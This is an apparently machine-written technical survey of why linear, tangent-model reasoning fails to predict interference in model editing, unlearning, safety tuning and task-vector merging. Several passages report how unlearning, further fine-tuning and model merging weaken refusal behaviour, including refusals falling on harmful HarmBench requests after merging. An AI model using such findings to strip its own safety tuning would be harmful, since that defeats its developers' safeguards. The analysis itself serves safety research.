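# Limits of linear reasoning about interference in model editing, unlearning and safety tuning

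## What it means to reason linearly about side effects

Model editing, machine unlearning and safety tuning change the behaviour of a trained language model without retraining it from scratch. A language model uses millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, to compute probabilities for the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. All three methods alter weights to change one part of the model's behaviour and leave the rest as it was.

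Model editing changes a model's weights to rewrite a fact. To make a model name a different capital of France, for example, an editor looks for a change that produces the new answer, even when the question is reworded. Some related facts should change as a result, and *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced the term "ripple effects" for these implied updates.

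In unlearning, the developer picks a forget set, the data whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, the data on which the model should behave as before. Some researchers use editing methods for unlearning, and *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) lists incomplete removal and damage to unrelated capabilities among the risks.

Safety tuning trains a model to refuse harmful requests. It may have side effects on other behavior, and later fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) may weaken the refusals, which whoever fine-tunes the model wants to keep. Refusals on different topics may also be linked in unexpected ways. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used unlearning to make a Mistral and a Qwen model refuse less often on one concept, safety, and refusals also fell on cybersecurity and bias.

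In model editing, unlearning and safety tuning, interference occurs when an update aimed at one thing changes behaviour that was meant to stay fixed. People who argue that their update causes no interference usually point out that it is small, that its direction is unrelated to what they want to keep, or that the model still answers a set of unrelated test questions as before. The first two arguments rely on treating the model as linear around its current weights.

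### Expanding a model around its current weights

Write θ for the list of a model's n weights and Δ for a change to them. Take one output of the model on an input x, for instance the score it gives to the token "Paris" before it converts scores into probabilities (the logit), and call it f(x; θ). A Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its derivatives at that point, gives the output after the change:

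f(x; θ + Δ) = f(x; θ) + ∇f(x; θ)·Δ + ½ Δᵀ ∇²f(x; θ) Δ + …

The gradient ∇f contains one slope for each of the n weights, and its product with Δ is the first-order effect. The next term contains the second derivatives ∇²f, which measure how the slopes change as the weights move. A model has many outputs, and their gradients, stacked as rows, form the Jacobian J(x). Reasoning linearly about an update means keeping J(x)Δ and dropping the higher-order terms. Using the Jacobian at the starting weights for every Δ replaces the model with its tangent model, f(x; θ) + J(x)Δ. The tangent model is linear only in the weight change, and can depend on the text x in as complicated a way as the original model does.

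Gradient descent on an example x′ moves the weights along that example's gradient. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, put this movement into the first-order term and obtained the change at any other input x:

change in f(x) ≈ −η χ ⟨∇f(x), ∇f(x′)⟩

Here η is the step size, χ is the slope of the training loss with respect to the output on x′, and the angle brackets are the inner product of the two gradients, called the "neural tangent kernel". If two inputs have perpendicular gradients, a training step on one does not change the output on the other, to first order. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the matching formula for the log-probabilities of the first token in a language model's answer, with a remainder that shrinks with the square of the step size.

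The formula covers one training step. For it to describe a whole training run, Malladi and colleagues require that the first-order prediction of each step is accurate and that the gradients stay close to their values before training. They tested the kernel on 14 language tasks, and it performed well only with a meaningful prompt that phrased the task as filling in a blank in a sentence.

A loss, the single number that scores a model's outputs, has an expansion of the same form:

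L(θ + Δ) = L(θ) + ∇L·Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ + …

H is the Hessian, the n-by-n matrix of second derivatives of the loss. For a model that outputs probabilities there is a close relative, the Fisher information matrix:

F = E[ ∇log p(y|x) ∇log p(y|x)ᵀ ]

The average E runs over prompts x and over answers y that the model itself would give. F measures how fast the output distribution changes along each direction in weight space. For small Δ, ½ ΔᵀFΔ approximates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's output distributions before and after the change, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measures damage to a kept skill in this way. It assumes that the starting model is already optimal for the skill, so the first-order term vanishes and the damage is ½ ΔᵀFΔ plus a third-order remainder.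 This assumption holds by definition if every departure from the old behaviour counts as damage, because the old model is then the optimum.

### The case for isolation

Springer and colleagues set out the best geometric argument for isolation in order to dispute it. The argument assumes that the behaviour to be kept depends on only d of the n directions in weight space, and that an unrelated update points in a random direction. On average, the squared length of a random update is spread equally across all n directions, so about d/n of it falls in the d sensitive ones. If 1,000 directions control a model's refusals and the model has 7 billion weights, those directions receive about one part in seven million of the update's squared length, which means the update's component along them is about 0.04% of its full length. The expected damage from an update of length η is η²Tr(F)/2n, where the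 trace, Tr(F), is the sum of the curvatures along all n directions. The damage therefore depends on the average curvature, which stays low even if a few directions are very sharp, as long as billions of others are nearly flat.

Current papers rely on this. *Holder Policy Optimisation* (2026) assumes that the gradients for different tokens in a sequence are perpendicular, arguing that in billions of dimensions any two distinct gradients are "statistically bound to be nearly orthogonal". It also argues that tokens with different functions use different neurons.

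*Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) provides some direct evidence in favour. It reports gradients from 200 small batches in Janus-Pro-7B, a model that both interprets and produces images. The cosine between the two tasks' gradients (1 for parallel vectors, 0 for perpendicular ones) averaged −0.0001, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The conclusion therefore held for this pair of tasks, but the premise that gradients behave like random vectors held less well. Gradients from successive batches of the understanding task had an average cosine of 0.04, so they are not random vectors. The cosines between tasks also had a standard deviation of 0.0029, which is the spread random vectors would show in about 120,000 dimensions. In 7 billion dimensions, the spread would be over two hundred times smaller. The n that matters for the d/n estimate may therefore be far below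 the number of weights.

The case for linear reasoning also depends on updates being small, because the first-order effect of an update shrinks in proportion to its size and the second-order effect shrinks with the square. In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues show that if the Jacobian changes by at most β per unit of movement (in root mean square over the inputs), the mean squared gap between a model and its tangent model is at most β²‖Δ‖⁴/3. There is also a theoretical reason to expect β to be small in large models. According to *On the linearity of large non-linear models* (2020), the second derivatives of certain networks shrink as one over the square root of the width, so very wide ones become nearly linear in their weights. The paper also warns that not all large models have this property.

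Measurements on language models suggest that a first-order expansion is accurate, at least when the weights change little. In *Efficient Ensemble for Fine-tuning Language Models on Multiple Datasets*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied LoRA, which trains only a low-rank addition to the weight matrices, and similar methods. The added weights moved by less than 0.2% of the norm of the full model. On models with up to 34 billion weights, the expansion's estimate of the fine-tuned output was off by less than 1%, or less than 3% when the base model's weights had been rounded to save memory. The same group's earlier paper, *Scalable Fine-tuning from Multiple Data Sources* (2024), covered twelve models. The squared error, divided by the squared output, was mostly between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, and in most of the models it rose to around 5 × 10⁻³ at the largest weight change tested, 0.25%.

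These figures are weaker evidence about interference than they seem, because both studies divide the error by the output rather than by the change in the output. Suppose an output moves from 10 to 10.2. A tangent model that predicted no change would be off by 2%, and its squared relative error would be 4 × 10⁻⁴, well within the range reported in the 2024 study. Side effects are often small compared with the outputs they disturb, so a method could miss all of them and still score well. Both studies also measured the error on the tasks used for fine-tuning, and the 2024 study started from a model already trained on all of those tasks. The studies do show that a linear model can predict fine-tuning losses, to within about 5% in the 2025 study.

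*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison less favorable to the linear approximation. It compares the outputs of a fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a model with 125 million weights, with those of its linearized counterpart. On a grammar-judgment task, a strong penalty on leaving the starting weights cut the distance moved from 0.96 to 0.28. The gap between the two sets of outputs fell only from 1.47 to 1.06, whereas an error purely quadratic in that distance would have fallen about twelvefold. Part of the gap probably arises because the linearized model follows its own path through training. Even so, staying close to the starting weights increased linearity much less than the expansion suggests.

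### Interference in a model with no curvature at all

Suppose the tangent model is exact, as it is for a model with two weights, a and b, whose output is a on the first input and 0.6a + 0.8b on the second. The two gradients are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), each of length 1, and the cosine between them is 0.6. An editor who wants to raise the first output by 1 follows its gradient and raises a by 1. This also raises the second output by exactly 0.6, even though the model has no higher-order terms.

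Making the update smaller does not shrink the side effect relative to the intended effect. If the update raises the first output by only 0.01, the second still rises by 0.006, which is 60% as much. Awasthi and colleagues make the same point in general with a lower bound on spillover that depends on overlap, so small movement alone cannot prevent it. Knowing which gradient to avoid does help. The update (1, −0.75) raises the first output by 1 and leaves the second unchanged, though it is 25% longer.

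Raising one output by 1 along its own gradient changes a second output, which is meant to stay fixed, by the cosine between the two gradients times the ratio of the second gradient's length to the first's. If the second gradient is a hundred times longer, a cosine of 0.006 produces a side effect of 0.6, the same as a cosine of 0.6 between gradients of equal length. A tiny cosine is therefore weak evidence of a small side effect without the gradient lengths.

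To leave an output unchanged, an update has to be perpendicular to that output's gradient, and being perpendicular to another update does not ensure this. The updates (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular to each other, but they move the second output by 0.6 and 0.8 respectively. *RAIN-Merging* (2026) aims to combine a reasoning model with an instruction-following model from the same family without disturbing the format of the reasoning. In models of 1.5 and 14 billion weights, the weight changes that produced the two models were nearly perpendicular in their main directions, with average cosines below 0.1 apart from a few exceptions. The paper proves that this does not imply unchanged outputs.

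Gradient overlap sometimes predicts side effects very well for single facts, but it does worse for whole tasks. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) reports that the cosine between the gradients of two related facts tracks how far an edit to one carries over to the other, with correlations as high as 0.85. Li and colleagues averaged the gradients within each of 38 instruction tasks, and the cosines between these averages correlated at less than 0.2 with the loss after training on pairs of tasks. Averaging over a varied task may hide the overlaps that matter, and gradients have more time to change during a full training run than during an edit.

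The kind of training may matter too. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) argues theoretically that under ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the gradients of distinct tasks share a dominant direction. Averaging over examples cannot remove this direction, so the cosine between the gradients stays above a positive floor. In reinforcement learning, the examples carry weights that sum to zero, so the shared part cancels. This analysis rests on an added assumption about the geometry of the gradients, but it would fit the near-zero cosines in Janus-Pro-7B. Those cosines come from a study of direct preference optimisation, which subtracts the gradient of a rejected answer from that of a preferred one and should cancel a shared direction in much the same way.

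### Two things called curvature

Writers on this subject often explain damage by "curvature", a word that covers two separate things. Suppose the second output of the earlier two-weight linear model is already correct, and we score it with half the squared error. The loss is then at its minimum, so its gradient is zero, and a first-order estimate of the damage from any update is also zero. But the update (1, 0) moves the output by 0.6 and raises the loss to 0.18, so all of the damage is second-order even though the model is linear.

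The curvature here comes from the loss. A squared error is a parabola however simple the model is, and losses on probabilities are curved too. Suppose the second output is the logit of "yes" to a yes-or-no question. A shift of 0.6 then produces a KL divergence of about 0.045 if the model was undecided, and about 0.002 if it was 99% sure. The overlap is the same in both cases, but the Fisher matrix is about 25 times larger when the model is undecided.

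Model nonlinearity is a change in the Jacobian itself. Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024), in *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization*, separate the two by splitting the Hessian of a loss:

H = JᵀH_zJ + ∇_zL·∇²z

where z stands for the model's outputs and H_z for the second derivatives of the loss with respect to those outputs. The first part, the Gauss-Newton matrix, is the Hessian one would get after replacing the model with its tangent model. For the usual losses on probabilities it equals the Fisher matrix. Only the second part contains second derivatives of the model. As the textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) notes, the Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix coincide when the model is linear.

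The second part also vanishes wherever the model fits the data, because ∇_zL is zero there. At the minimum of a kept loss, therefore, even a strongly nonlinear network has a Hessian made up entirely of the linear part. Large eigenvalues in the Hessian or the Fisher matrix show that some directions are sensitive, but not whether the tangent model is accurate.

Nonlinearity can cause side effects that the tangent model misses. Suppose the second output becomes 0.6a + 0.8b + 0.5a², and the update starts from a = b = 0. The gradient there is still (0.6, 0.8), so the tangent model still predicts that the corrected update (1, −0.75) leaves this output unchanged. The output actually moves by 0.5, because the gradient has changed to (1.6, 0.8) by the time a reaches 1. Scaling the update down shrinks this side effect faster than the intended change, whereas a side effect from overlap shrinks in proportion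 to the intended change. At a tenth of the size, the intended change is 0.1 and the unintended one is 0.005, so the ratio drops from 50% to 5%. The damage to the kept loss scales with the fourth power of the update, so it falls ten-thousandfold, while damage from overlap alone would fall only a hundredfold. (Springer and colleagues derive a related fourth-power law for damage over training time.) Scaling an update down and measuring the side effect is therefore an easy way to tell the two causes apart.

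### Four ways an isolation argument can fail

The first is overlap, where the update moves the model along directions that the kept behaviour also depends on. The tangent model would have predicted the side effect if someone had computed it for the right inputs. The high-dimensional argument rules out overlap only for random updates, and Springer and colleagues object that fine-tuning updates are highly structured by the task.

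An argument can also be right about the overlap but wrong about the higher-order terms. The update may be perpendicular to every sensitive direction at the starting weights, but Springer and colleagues stress that these directions rotate as the weights move, so a direction that was safe at the start may become dangerous later.

Side effects that are negligible for one edit can add up over many. Suppose each of 1,000 edits shifts an output that is meant to stay the same by 0.001, which is too little to notice. The shifts add up to about 0.03 if their signs are random, but to 1 if they all have the same sign. Analyzing a single edit cannot show which will happen, and each new edit starts from weights that the earlier ones have changed.

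Finally, the test may miss the change. The usual check on an edit is locality, the share of unrelated test prompts on which the edited model answers as before. This check misses changes on prompts outside the test set. According to the ripple-effects benchmark paper, an edit to the capital of France should not affect the population of Poland, "yet this is not explicitly checked". The check can also miss damage on the prompts it does cover. If the right answer's logit is 2 higher than the next highest and an edit cuts that lead by 0.6, the model still gives the right answer and the test records no change. If each further edit cuts the lead by the same amount, the second and third also pass, but the fourth changes the answer.

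## Adding and subtracting task vectors

Fine-tuning a model on a task moves its weights from θ₀ to θ*. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) named the difference, τ = θ* − θ₀, a task vector. They showed that adding the vectors of several tasks to the original weights, θ₀ + α(τ₁ + … + τ_T), gives one model with all of the skills, and that subtracting a vector, θ₀ − ατ, makes the model worse at that task. The developer picks the coefficient α by trying several values on held-out data. Neither operation needs further training. Nothing in the procedure trains the vectors not to interfere with each other's tasks, so if it works, something else must be limiting interference.

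Most of the experiments used CLIP, a model that classifies images by comparing them with written class names. The eight tasks included classifying satellite images, traffic signs and house numbers. Adding the vectors of two tasks kept, on average, 98.9% of the two specialised models' accuracy, and the best sum of all eight kept 91.2%. Subtracting a vector from the largest CLIP model cut average accuracy on the unwanted task from 64.8% to 19.0%. Accuracy on ImageNet, a general photo benchmark used as the control, fell from 75.5% to 72.9%.

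Subtraction also worked on a language model. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on Wikipedia text rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Training the model directly to do badly on the toxic comments raised that perplexity above ten billion. *Task Vector Bases* (2025) lists later uses of subtraction to reduce untruthfulness, social bias and hallucination.

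The small loss on ImageNet partly reflects how researchers choose α. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) describes choosing the coefficient that most reduces performance on the unwanted task while keeping at least 95% of the model's ImageNet accuracy. The benchmark therefore measures how much forgetting is possible within a fixed limit on interference, and is less informative about how much interference subtraction causes.

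### The linear explanation and how it failed

If a model behaves like its tangent model, the effects of two task vectors simply add up:

f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂) = f(x; θ₀) + α₁J(x)τ₁ + α₂J(x)τ₂

Fine-tuning usually moves the weights very little, which may keep it in this linear regime, but additivity alone is not enough for task arithmetic to work. The term J(x)τ₂ must also be close to zero on the inputs of task 1, or the vector for task 2 will change the model's answers on task 1.

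Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors are typically close to perpendicular, with the largest exceptions among tasks that involve similar images, such as digits. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, still says that addition assumes the vectors are nearly perpendicular, though it warns that interactions between them can produce behaviour that simple linear models do not predict. The two-weight example in the previous section showed that J(x)τ₂ need not be small even when the vectors are perpendicular.

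Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested the linear explanation. They fine-tuned three sizes of CLIP in the ordinary way, then applied the resulting task vectors to the tangent model instead of the real one. If fine-tuning had stayed in the linear regime, the two models would perform about equally well. The table gives their results for the smallest and largest sizes, in percent. Figures in brackets are relative to models fine-tuned on one task each.

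| | Sum of eight tasks, ViT-B/32 | Sum of eight tasks, ViT-L/14 | Unwanted task after subtraction, ViT-B/32 | Unwanted task after subtraction, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.4 | 64.4 | 48.4 | 64.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, real model | 71.4 (76.5) | 85.1 (88.8) | 24.0 | 18.0 |
| Same task vectors, tangent model | 57.1 (81.9) | 75.2 (90.0) | 14.8 | 12.1 |
| Fine-tuning in the tangent model | 76.5 (85.4) | 88.5 (93.5) | 10.9 | 7.9 |

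The tangent model did much worse even on single tasks, which shows that fine-tuning had left the linear regime. Dividing the absolute figures by the relative ones gives a single-task average of roughly 70% for the tangent version of ViT-B/32, compared with more than 90% for the real model.

Much of what nonlinearity contributes remains when task vectors are added. With added vectors, ViT-B/32 reached 71.4% accuracy in the real model but 57.1% in the tangent model. If the nonlinear part helped on single tasks but dropped out under addition, as a defender of the linear explanation might suppose, the two models should have done equally well. By the same rough calculation, the real model was about as accurate on all eight tasks at once as the tangent model was on one at a time.

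Task arithmetic can evidently work without linearity, but departures from linearity seem to make interference worse. After addition, the tangent model kept 81.9% of its single-task accuracy, while the real model kept 76.5%. Subtraction also made the tangent model forget more than the real model, at nearly the same ImageNet accuracy.

### Weight disentanglement

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues proposed a different condition, which does not require the model to be linear. Write D_t for the set of inputs that belong to task t, and suppose that these sets do not overlap. A model is weight disentangled if

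f(x; θ₀ + Σ α_tτ_t) = g₀(x) + Σ g_t(x; α_tτ_t)

where g_t is zero for every input outside D_t, and g₀ is zero for every input inside any of the sets. On the inputs of task t, the combined model then behaves as if only α_tτ_t had been added, and on inputs that belong to no task it behaves like the original.

The functions g_t can be arbitrarily nonlinear. For example, a model with two weights, a and b, that start at zero might output a + a² on task 1 and b + b² on task 2. With the task vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), this model is perfectly disentangled, though neither output is linear in the weights. The linear two-weight model from the previous section is not disentangled, because both of its outputs depend on a.

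Real models are disentangled only to a degree, which the disentanglement error measures for a pair of tasks:

ξ(α₁, α₂) = Σ_{t=1,2} E_{x∈D_t}[ dist( f(x; θ₀ + α_tτ_t), f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂) ) ]

The distance is 1 if the two models predict different classes and 0 if they agree. The error is therefore the share of task 1 images whose predicted class changes when the task 2 vector is added, plus the share of task 2 images whose predicted class changes when the task 1 vector is added. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues computed this error at 400 pairs of coefficients between −3 and 3, using 2,048 test images from each dataset, and plotted the results as heatmaps.

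In ViT-B/32, the error is low in a region around the starting weights and rises once both coefficients exceed 1. This fits the experience that the best coefficient for addition is usually below 1. Part of the pattern is automatic, since ξ(0, 0) is zero for any model. The extent of the low-error region is more informative, because the region has to reach coefficients at which the vectors improve performance on their tasks. It extends further in the tangent models than in the real ones. Like locality tests, the measure misses any shift in the scores that does not change the top answer.

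A control experiment shows that linearity is not sufficient either. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues repeated the addition test with networks that started from random weights. After ordinary fine-tuning, ViT-B/32 averaged 48.5% on single tasks, but the combined model scored 5.5%, about the same as the untrained network's 5.3%. Tangent models built around random weights reached 27.8% on single tasks and 3.8% after addition. The effects of the vectors add up exactly in these tangent models, yet addition still fails, so the vectors must overlap. Pre-training apparently helps separate them.

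Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues looked for this separation in the eigenfunctions of the neural tangent kernel, the basic patterns from which a tangent model builds its output. If the patterns used for each task are zero on the inputs of the others, the tasks cannot interfere in a tangent model. This condition is not always necessary, because patterns can also cancel out. In a pre-trained CLIP model, the patterns used for a satellite-image task were much stronger on satellite images than on photos of cars.

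*On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) reports that the internal features of a model with two task vectors added are approximately the sum of the features of two models with one vector each. This relation compares fine-tuned models with each other, so it could hold even where the tangent model at the starting weights is inaccurate.

### Fine-tuning the tangent model itself

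Task vectors interfere less in the tangent model, but the model is less accurate on individual tasks, partly because the vectors came from training a different model. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the tangent model directly, which recovered most of the missing single-task accuracy and preserved the disentanglement. Adding the resulting task vectors gave accuracy up to 5.8 percentage points higher than ordinary task arithmetic, and subtracting them lowered accuracy on the unwanted task by up to 13.1 points more.

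The result only works as a tangent model, so using it always requires computing a derivative along with the output. This makes it two to three times slower to run, and training takes about twice the memory. The advantage when adding task vectors shrank to 3.4 points in the largest model. In a classifier pre-trained on ImageNet labels instead of text, tangent training raised relative accuracy from 52.2% to 66.1% but lowered absolute accuracy from 54.9% to 41.8%, because the single-task models were much less accurate.

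### The linear premise in 2026

Weight disentanglement describes the outcome that developers want without explaining where it comes from, as Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, point out. Their own explanation goes back to the tangent model. For an input x of task t, adding both vectors to a tangent model gives f(x; θ₀) + J(x)(τ_t + τ_j), and adding only τ_t gives f(x; θ₀) + J(x)τ_t. The two are equal exactly when

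J(x)τ_j = 0 for every x in D_t

Disentanglement is then the same thing as each task vector being orthogonal to the other task's Jacobian.

The equivalence holds only under the linearization hypothesis, which failed in the 2023 experiments on these same CLIP models. Without that hypothesis, disentanglement for every small coefficient still implies J(x)τ_j = 0, as differentiating with respect to the coefficient shows. But J(x)τ_j = 0 no longer ensures disentanglement. In the curved two-weight model from the previous section, for example, an update orthogonal to the starting gradient still changed the output.

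Their method, OrthoReg, does not compute the Jacobian. It adds a penalty to fine-tuning, summed over the layers:

λ Σ ‖ΔWᵀΔW − I‖²

ΔW is the change to a layer's weight matrix and I is the identity matrix, so the penalty pushes the columns of each change to be perpendicular to one another and of length 1. The proof that this leads to J(x)τ_j ≈ 0 relies on two claims, that the penalty makes different task vectors perpendicular and that the Jacobian on a typical input of task t points in roughly the same direction as τ_t. It depends heavily on the second claim, but a task vector comes from training on many inputs whose gradients differ, and a vector perpendicular to their combined effect need not be perpendicular to each of them. The proof also assumes the tangent approximation, which needs small weight changes. If ordinary fine-tuning produces columns shorter than 1, the penalty lengthens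 them and may make the approximation less accurate.

OrthoReg improved both addition and subtraction. With ordinary fine-tuning of ViT-B/32, it raised the accuracy of the eight-task sum from 70.3% to 73.4%, and under subtraction it lowered accuracy on the unwanted task from 25.1% to 18.6%. Relative accuracy after addition rose far more, from 77.6% to 93.9%, which is only possible if the single-task models got worse. Dividing the figures suggests that their accuracy fell from about 91% to 78%. In ViT-L/14, relative accuracy reached 100.08%, which Liu, Yin and colleagues take as a sign of almost no interference, but the single-task average seems to have dropped there too, from about 94% to 88%. Part of the apparent reduction in interference therefore comes from comparing the merged models with weaker single-task models.

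OrthoReg's gains do not confirm the linear premise, because they were smaller in tangent models, which satisfy it exactly, than in ordinary models, which do not. Absolute accuracy rose by 0.9 to 1.7 points in tangent models and by 2.3 to 4.2 points in ordinary ones. Liu, Yin and colleagues argue that tangent training already makes task vectors perpendicular, which would leave less for OrthoReg to do. That is plausible, but so is the view that OrthoReg is a useful regularizer whose success has little to do with the tangent model.

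*A Spectral Framework for Universal Proxy Regularization in Model Merging* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a second paper with the same first author, tests what happens beyond the linear regime. It compares penalties that discourage a task vector from changing the model's outputs on ImageNet images, which stand in for the other tasks' data. The Jacobian penalty is the average of ‖J(x)τ‖², with J taken at the starting weights. The output-change penalty is the average of ‖f(x; θ₀ + τ) − f(x; θ₀)‖², computed by running the real model before and after the update. In a tangent model the two are identical. The table shows the accuracy of ViT-B/32 after adding eight task vectors. Without them, it scores 47.7%.

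| Fine-tuning | Penalty | Best coefficient | Coefficient 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 70.3 | 20.1 |
| Ordinary | Jacobian | 83.7 | 48.7 |
| Ordinary | Output change | 82.2 | 75.8 |
| Tangent model | None | 74.9 | 56.1 |
| Tangent model | Jacobian | 81.4 | 77.5 |
| Tangent model | Output change | 81.9 | 77.9 |

These numbers nearly separate the effect of overlap from that of model nonlinearity. The unpenalised tangent model loses 19 points when the coefficient rises to 1, and since it is linear, overlap must be the cause. The Jacobian penalty removes most of that overlap and cuts the loss to 4 points. The ordinary model still loses 35 points with the same penalty, presumably because the Jacobian has changed by the time all eight vectors are added at full strength. The output-change penalty depends much less on the starting Jacobian, and with it the ordinary model loses only 6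 points. The comparison is imperfect because ordinary and tangent training also produce different task vectors.

*Learning Not To Interfere* (2026) found that adding other task vectors to a fixed specialised model can degrade it. Its remedy is to train each specialised model to keep its predictions on its own task while matching the original model's predictions on the other tasks. This training improved merging in CLIP and in the Llama and Gemma language models. Like the output-change penalty, it constrains the model's outputs, so it does not need the tangent model to be accurate.

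The linear approach still does well when the coefficient is small. At the best coefficient, the Jacobian penalty raised the ordinary model's accuracy by 13 points, slightly more than the output-change penalty did, so a quantity computed entirely at the starting weights was enough to find most of the interference worth removing. In ViT-L/14, the Jacobian penalty also worked well at coefficient 1, where accuracy was 90.5%, compared with 91.6% at the best coefficient. Without a penalty, accuracy fell from 84.1% at the best coefficient to 29.5% at coefficient 1. Task arithmetic does not need the linear explanation. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025), a thesis that retells the 2023 work, attributes the method's success to weight directions that affect localized, task-specific areas of the model's behaviour, which a nonlinear model can also have.

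### Larger models, more tasks and longer training

Larger CLIP models show less interference. In tests by Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues, adding eight task vectors gave a relative accuracy of 76.5% in ViT-B/32, 80.0% in ViT-B/16 and 88.8% in ViT-L/14, and the region of low disentanglement error grew as well. They suggest that each weight has to change less when a model has more weights, which keeps the model closer to its tangent model. The gap between real and tangent models is smaller in larger models, which supports this.

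The evidence for language models is broader but less direct. In *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) made 10,866 merged models, each combining up to nine specialised versions of Qwen2.5, at sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion weights. With all nine merged, the average loss fell from 0.739 at 0.5 billion weights to 0.430 at 32 billion. They conclude that larger models are easier to merge. But larger models predict text better even without merging, so the lower loss does not by itself show that merging did less harm.

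They also found that the expected loss falls with the number k of merged models, roughly as a constant plus a term proportional to 1/k. Their derivation treats the task vectors as random draws with mean μ and covariance Σ, and gives each a coefficient of c/k. The averaged vector then has covariance Σ/k, and a second-order expansion of the loss gives

E[L] ≈ L(θ₀) + c g·μ + ½c² μᵀHμ + c² Tr(HΣ)/2k

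where g is the gradient of the loss and H its Hessian. The resulting curve fits the measurements very well (R² above 0.98). This is no evidence against linearity, despite the second-order terms, because a tangent model also has a curved loss and would produce the same 1/k term.

The averaging affects how these results compare with those on CLIP. Wang and colleagues reduce each vector's coefficient as k grows and average the loss over all nine domains, so adding another model can supply a missing skill and cancel some of the noise in the others. Ilharco and colleagues also found that average accuracy over all eight tasks rises as they add more vectors. The drop from 98.9% for pairs to 91.2% for all eight suggests that a merged model can keep less of each skill even as this average rises.

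Longer fine-tuning often improves a model's accuracy on its own task but lowers accuracy after merging. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) compared CLIP models after 256 and 2,048 training steps. The longer training raised single-task accuracy from 88.4% to 90.0%, but accuracy after merging with ordinary task arithmetic fell by about 3 points. On language tasks, single-task accuracy rose from 78.2% to 81.9%, while merged accuracy fell by at least 2.4 points with every merging method. The trend persisted for task arithmetic in T5 language models as large as 3 billion weights.

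The effect of longer training depends on how the vectors are combined. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) used LoRA to train Qwen 3.5 models with up to 4 billion weights on mathematics, code, instruction following, multilingual questions and safety. They trained for up to five times as long as it took to reach the lowest validation loss. Simply averaging the five models then lost 14 to 23 points. TIES, a method that discards small weight changes and resolves sign conflicts, did best with models trained well past the point of lowest loss. Much of the added interference must therefore come from small or conflicting changes that a merging method can filter out.

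Kozodoi and colleagues also measured the loss along a straight line between pairs of specialised models. The difference between the peak loss and the average loss at the two ends grew with training but stayed below 0.35. In a tangent model with the usual losses, the loss along this line cannot exceed the higher of the two ends. A peak above both ends would therefore be direct evidence of nonlinearity. Exceeding their average is not enough, since the two ends may simply have different losses.

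### Safety behaviour after merging

A merged model may refuse few harmful requests even when one of the models in the merge was trained for safety. Kozodoi and colleagues tested merged models on the harmful requests in HarmBench. For models with 4 billion weights trained for the optimal length, simple averaging gave a refusal rate of 25.5%, and TIES gave 53.5%. Some of the difference is due to dilution, since simple averaging keeps only a fifth of the safety vector. Dilution does not explain why the rate under simple averaging fell to 6.0% when the models were trained for five times the optimal length, because averaging still kept a fifth of the safety vector. Interference from the other four models is a likely cause, unless the safety model itself refused less after longer training.

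Under TIES, longer training raised the refusal rate of the 4-billion-weight model to as much as 68.5%. Kozodoi and colleagues conclude that the recipe that improves accuracy also strengthens safety, but the refusal rate of their 2-billion-weight model under TIES fell from 36.0% at the optimal training length to 16.5% at three times that length.

Merging an instruction-tuned model back toward its base model, which shrinks the task vector of instruction tuning, can weaken safety with little effect on knowledge. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) tested a range of mixtures for Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B. As the base model's share of the mixture grew, safety scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, fell toward the base model's level. Scores on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, barely moved, so a developer who checked only WMDP would have missed the loss of safety.

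The paper argues that any such mixture is "inherently at least as safe as the base model alone". This assumes that no mixture is less safe than both of the models being mixed. The sweep showed no large dip in safety on these two tests, but because the model is nonlinear, the safety of the two original models cannot rule one out.

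## Rewriting a single fact

A task vector comes from training on a whole dataset, and measuring its effect on another task requires running the full model. Rewriting one fact is a simpler case. The best-known editing methods use a formula to change one or a few weight matrices, and the same formula gives the exact side effect on every other fact at the edited layer.

### How ROME writes a fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, recalls facts such as which city the Space Needle is in. They added noise to the tokens of the subject ("The Space Needle") in 1,000 factual statements, which cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored the model's internal states one at a time. Restoring the state at the subject's last token in layer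 15 brought back 8.7 points. At that token, the largest effect of an MLP (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) was 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention, which moves information between tokens.

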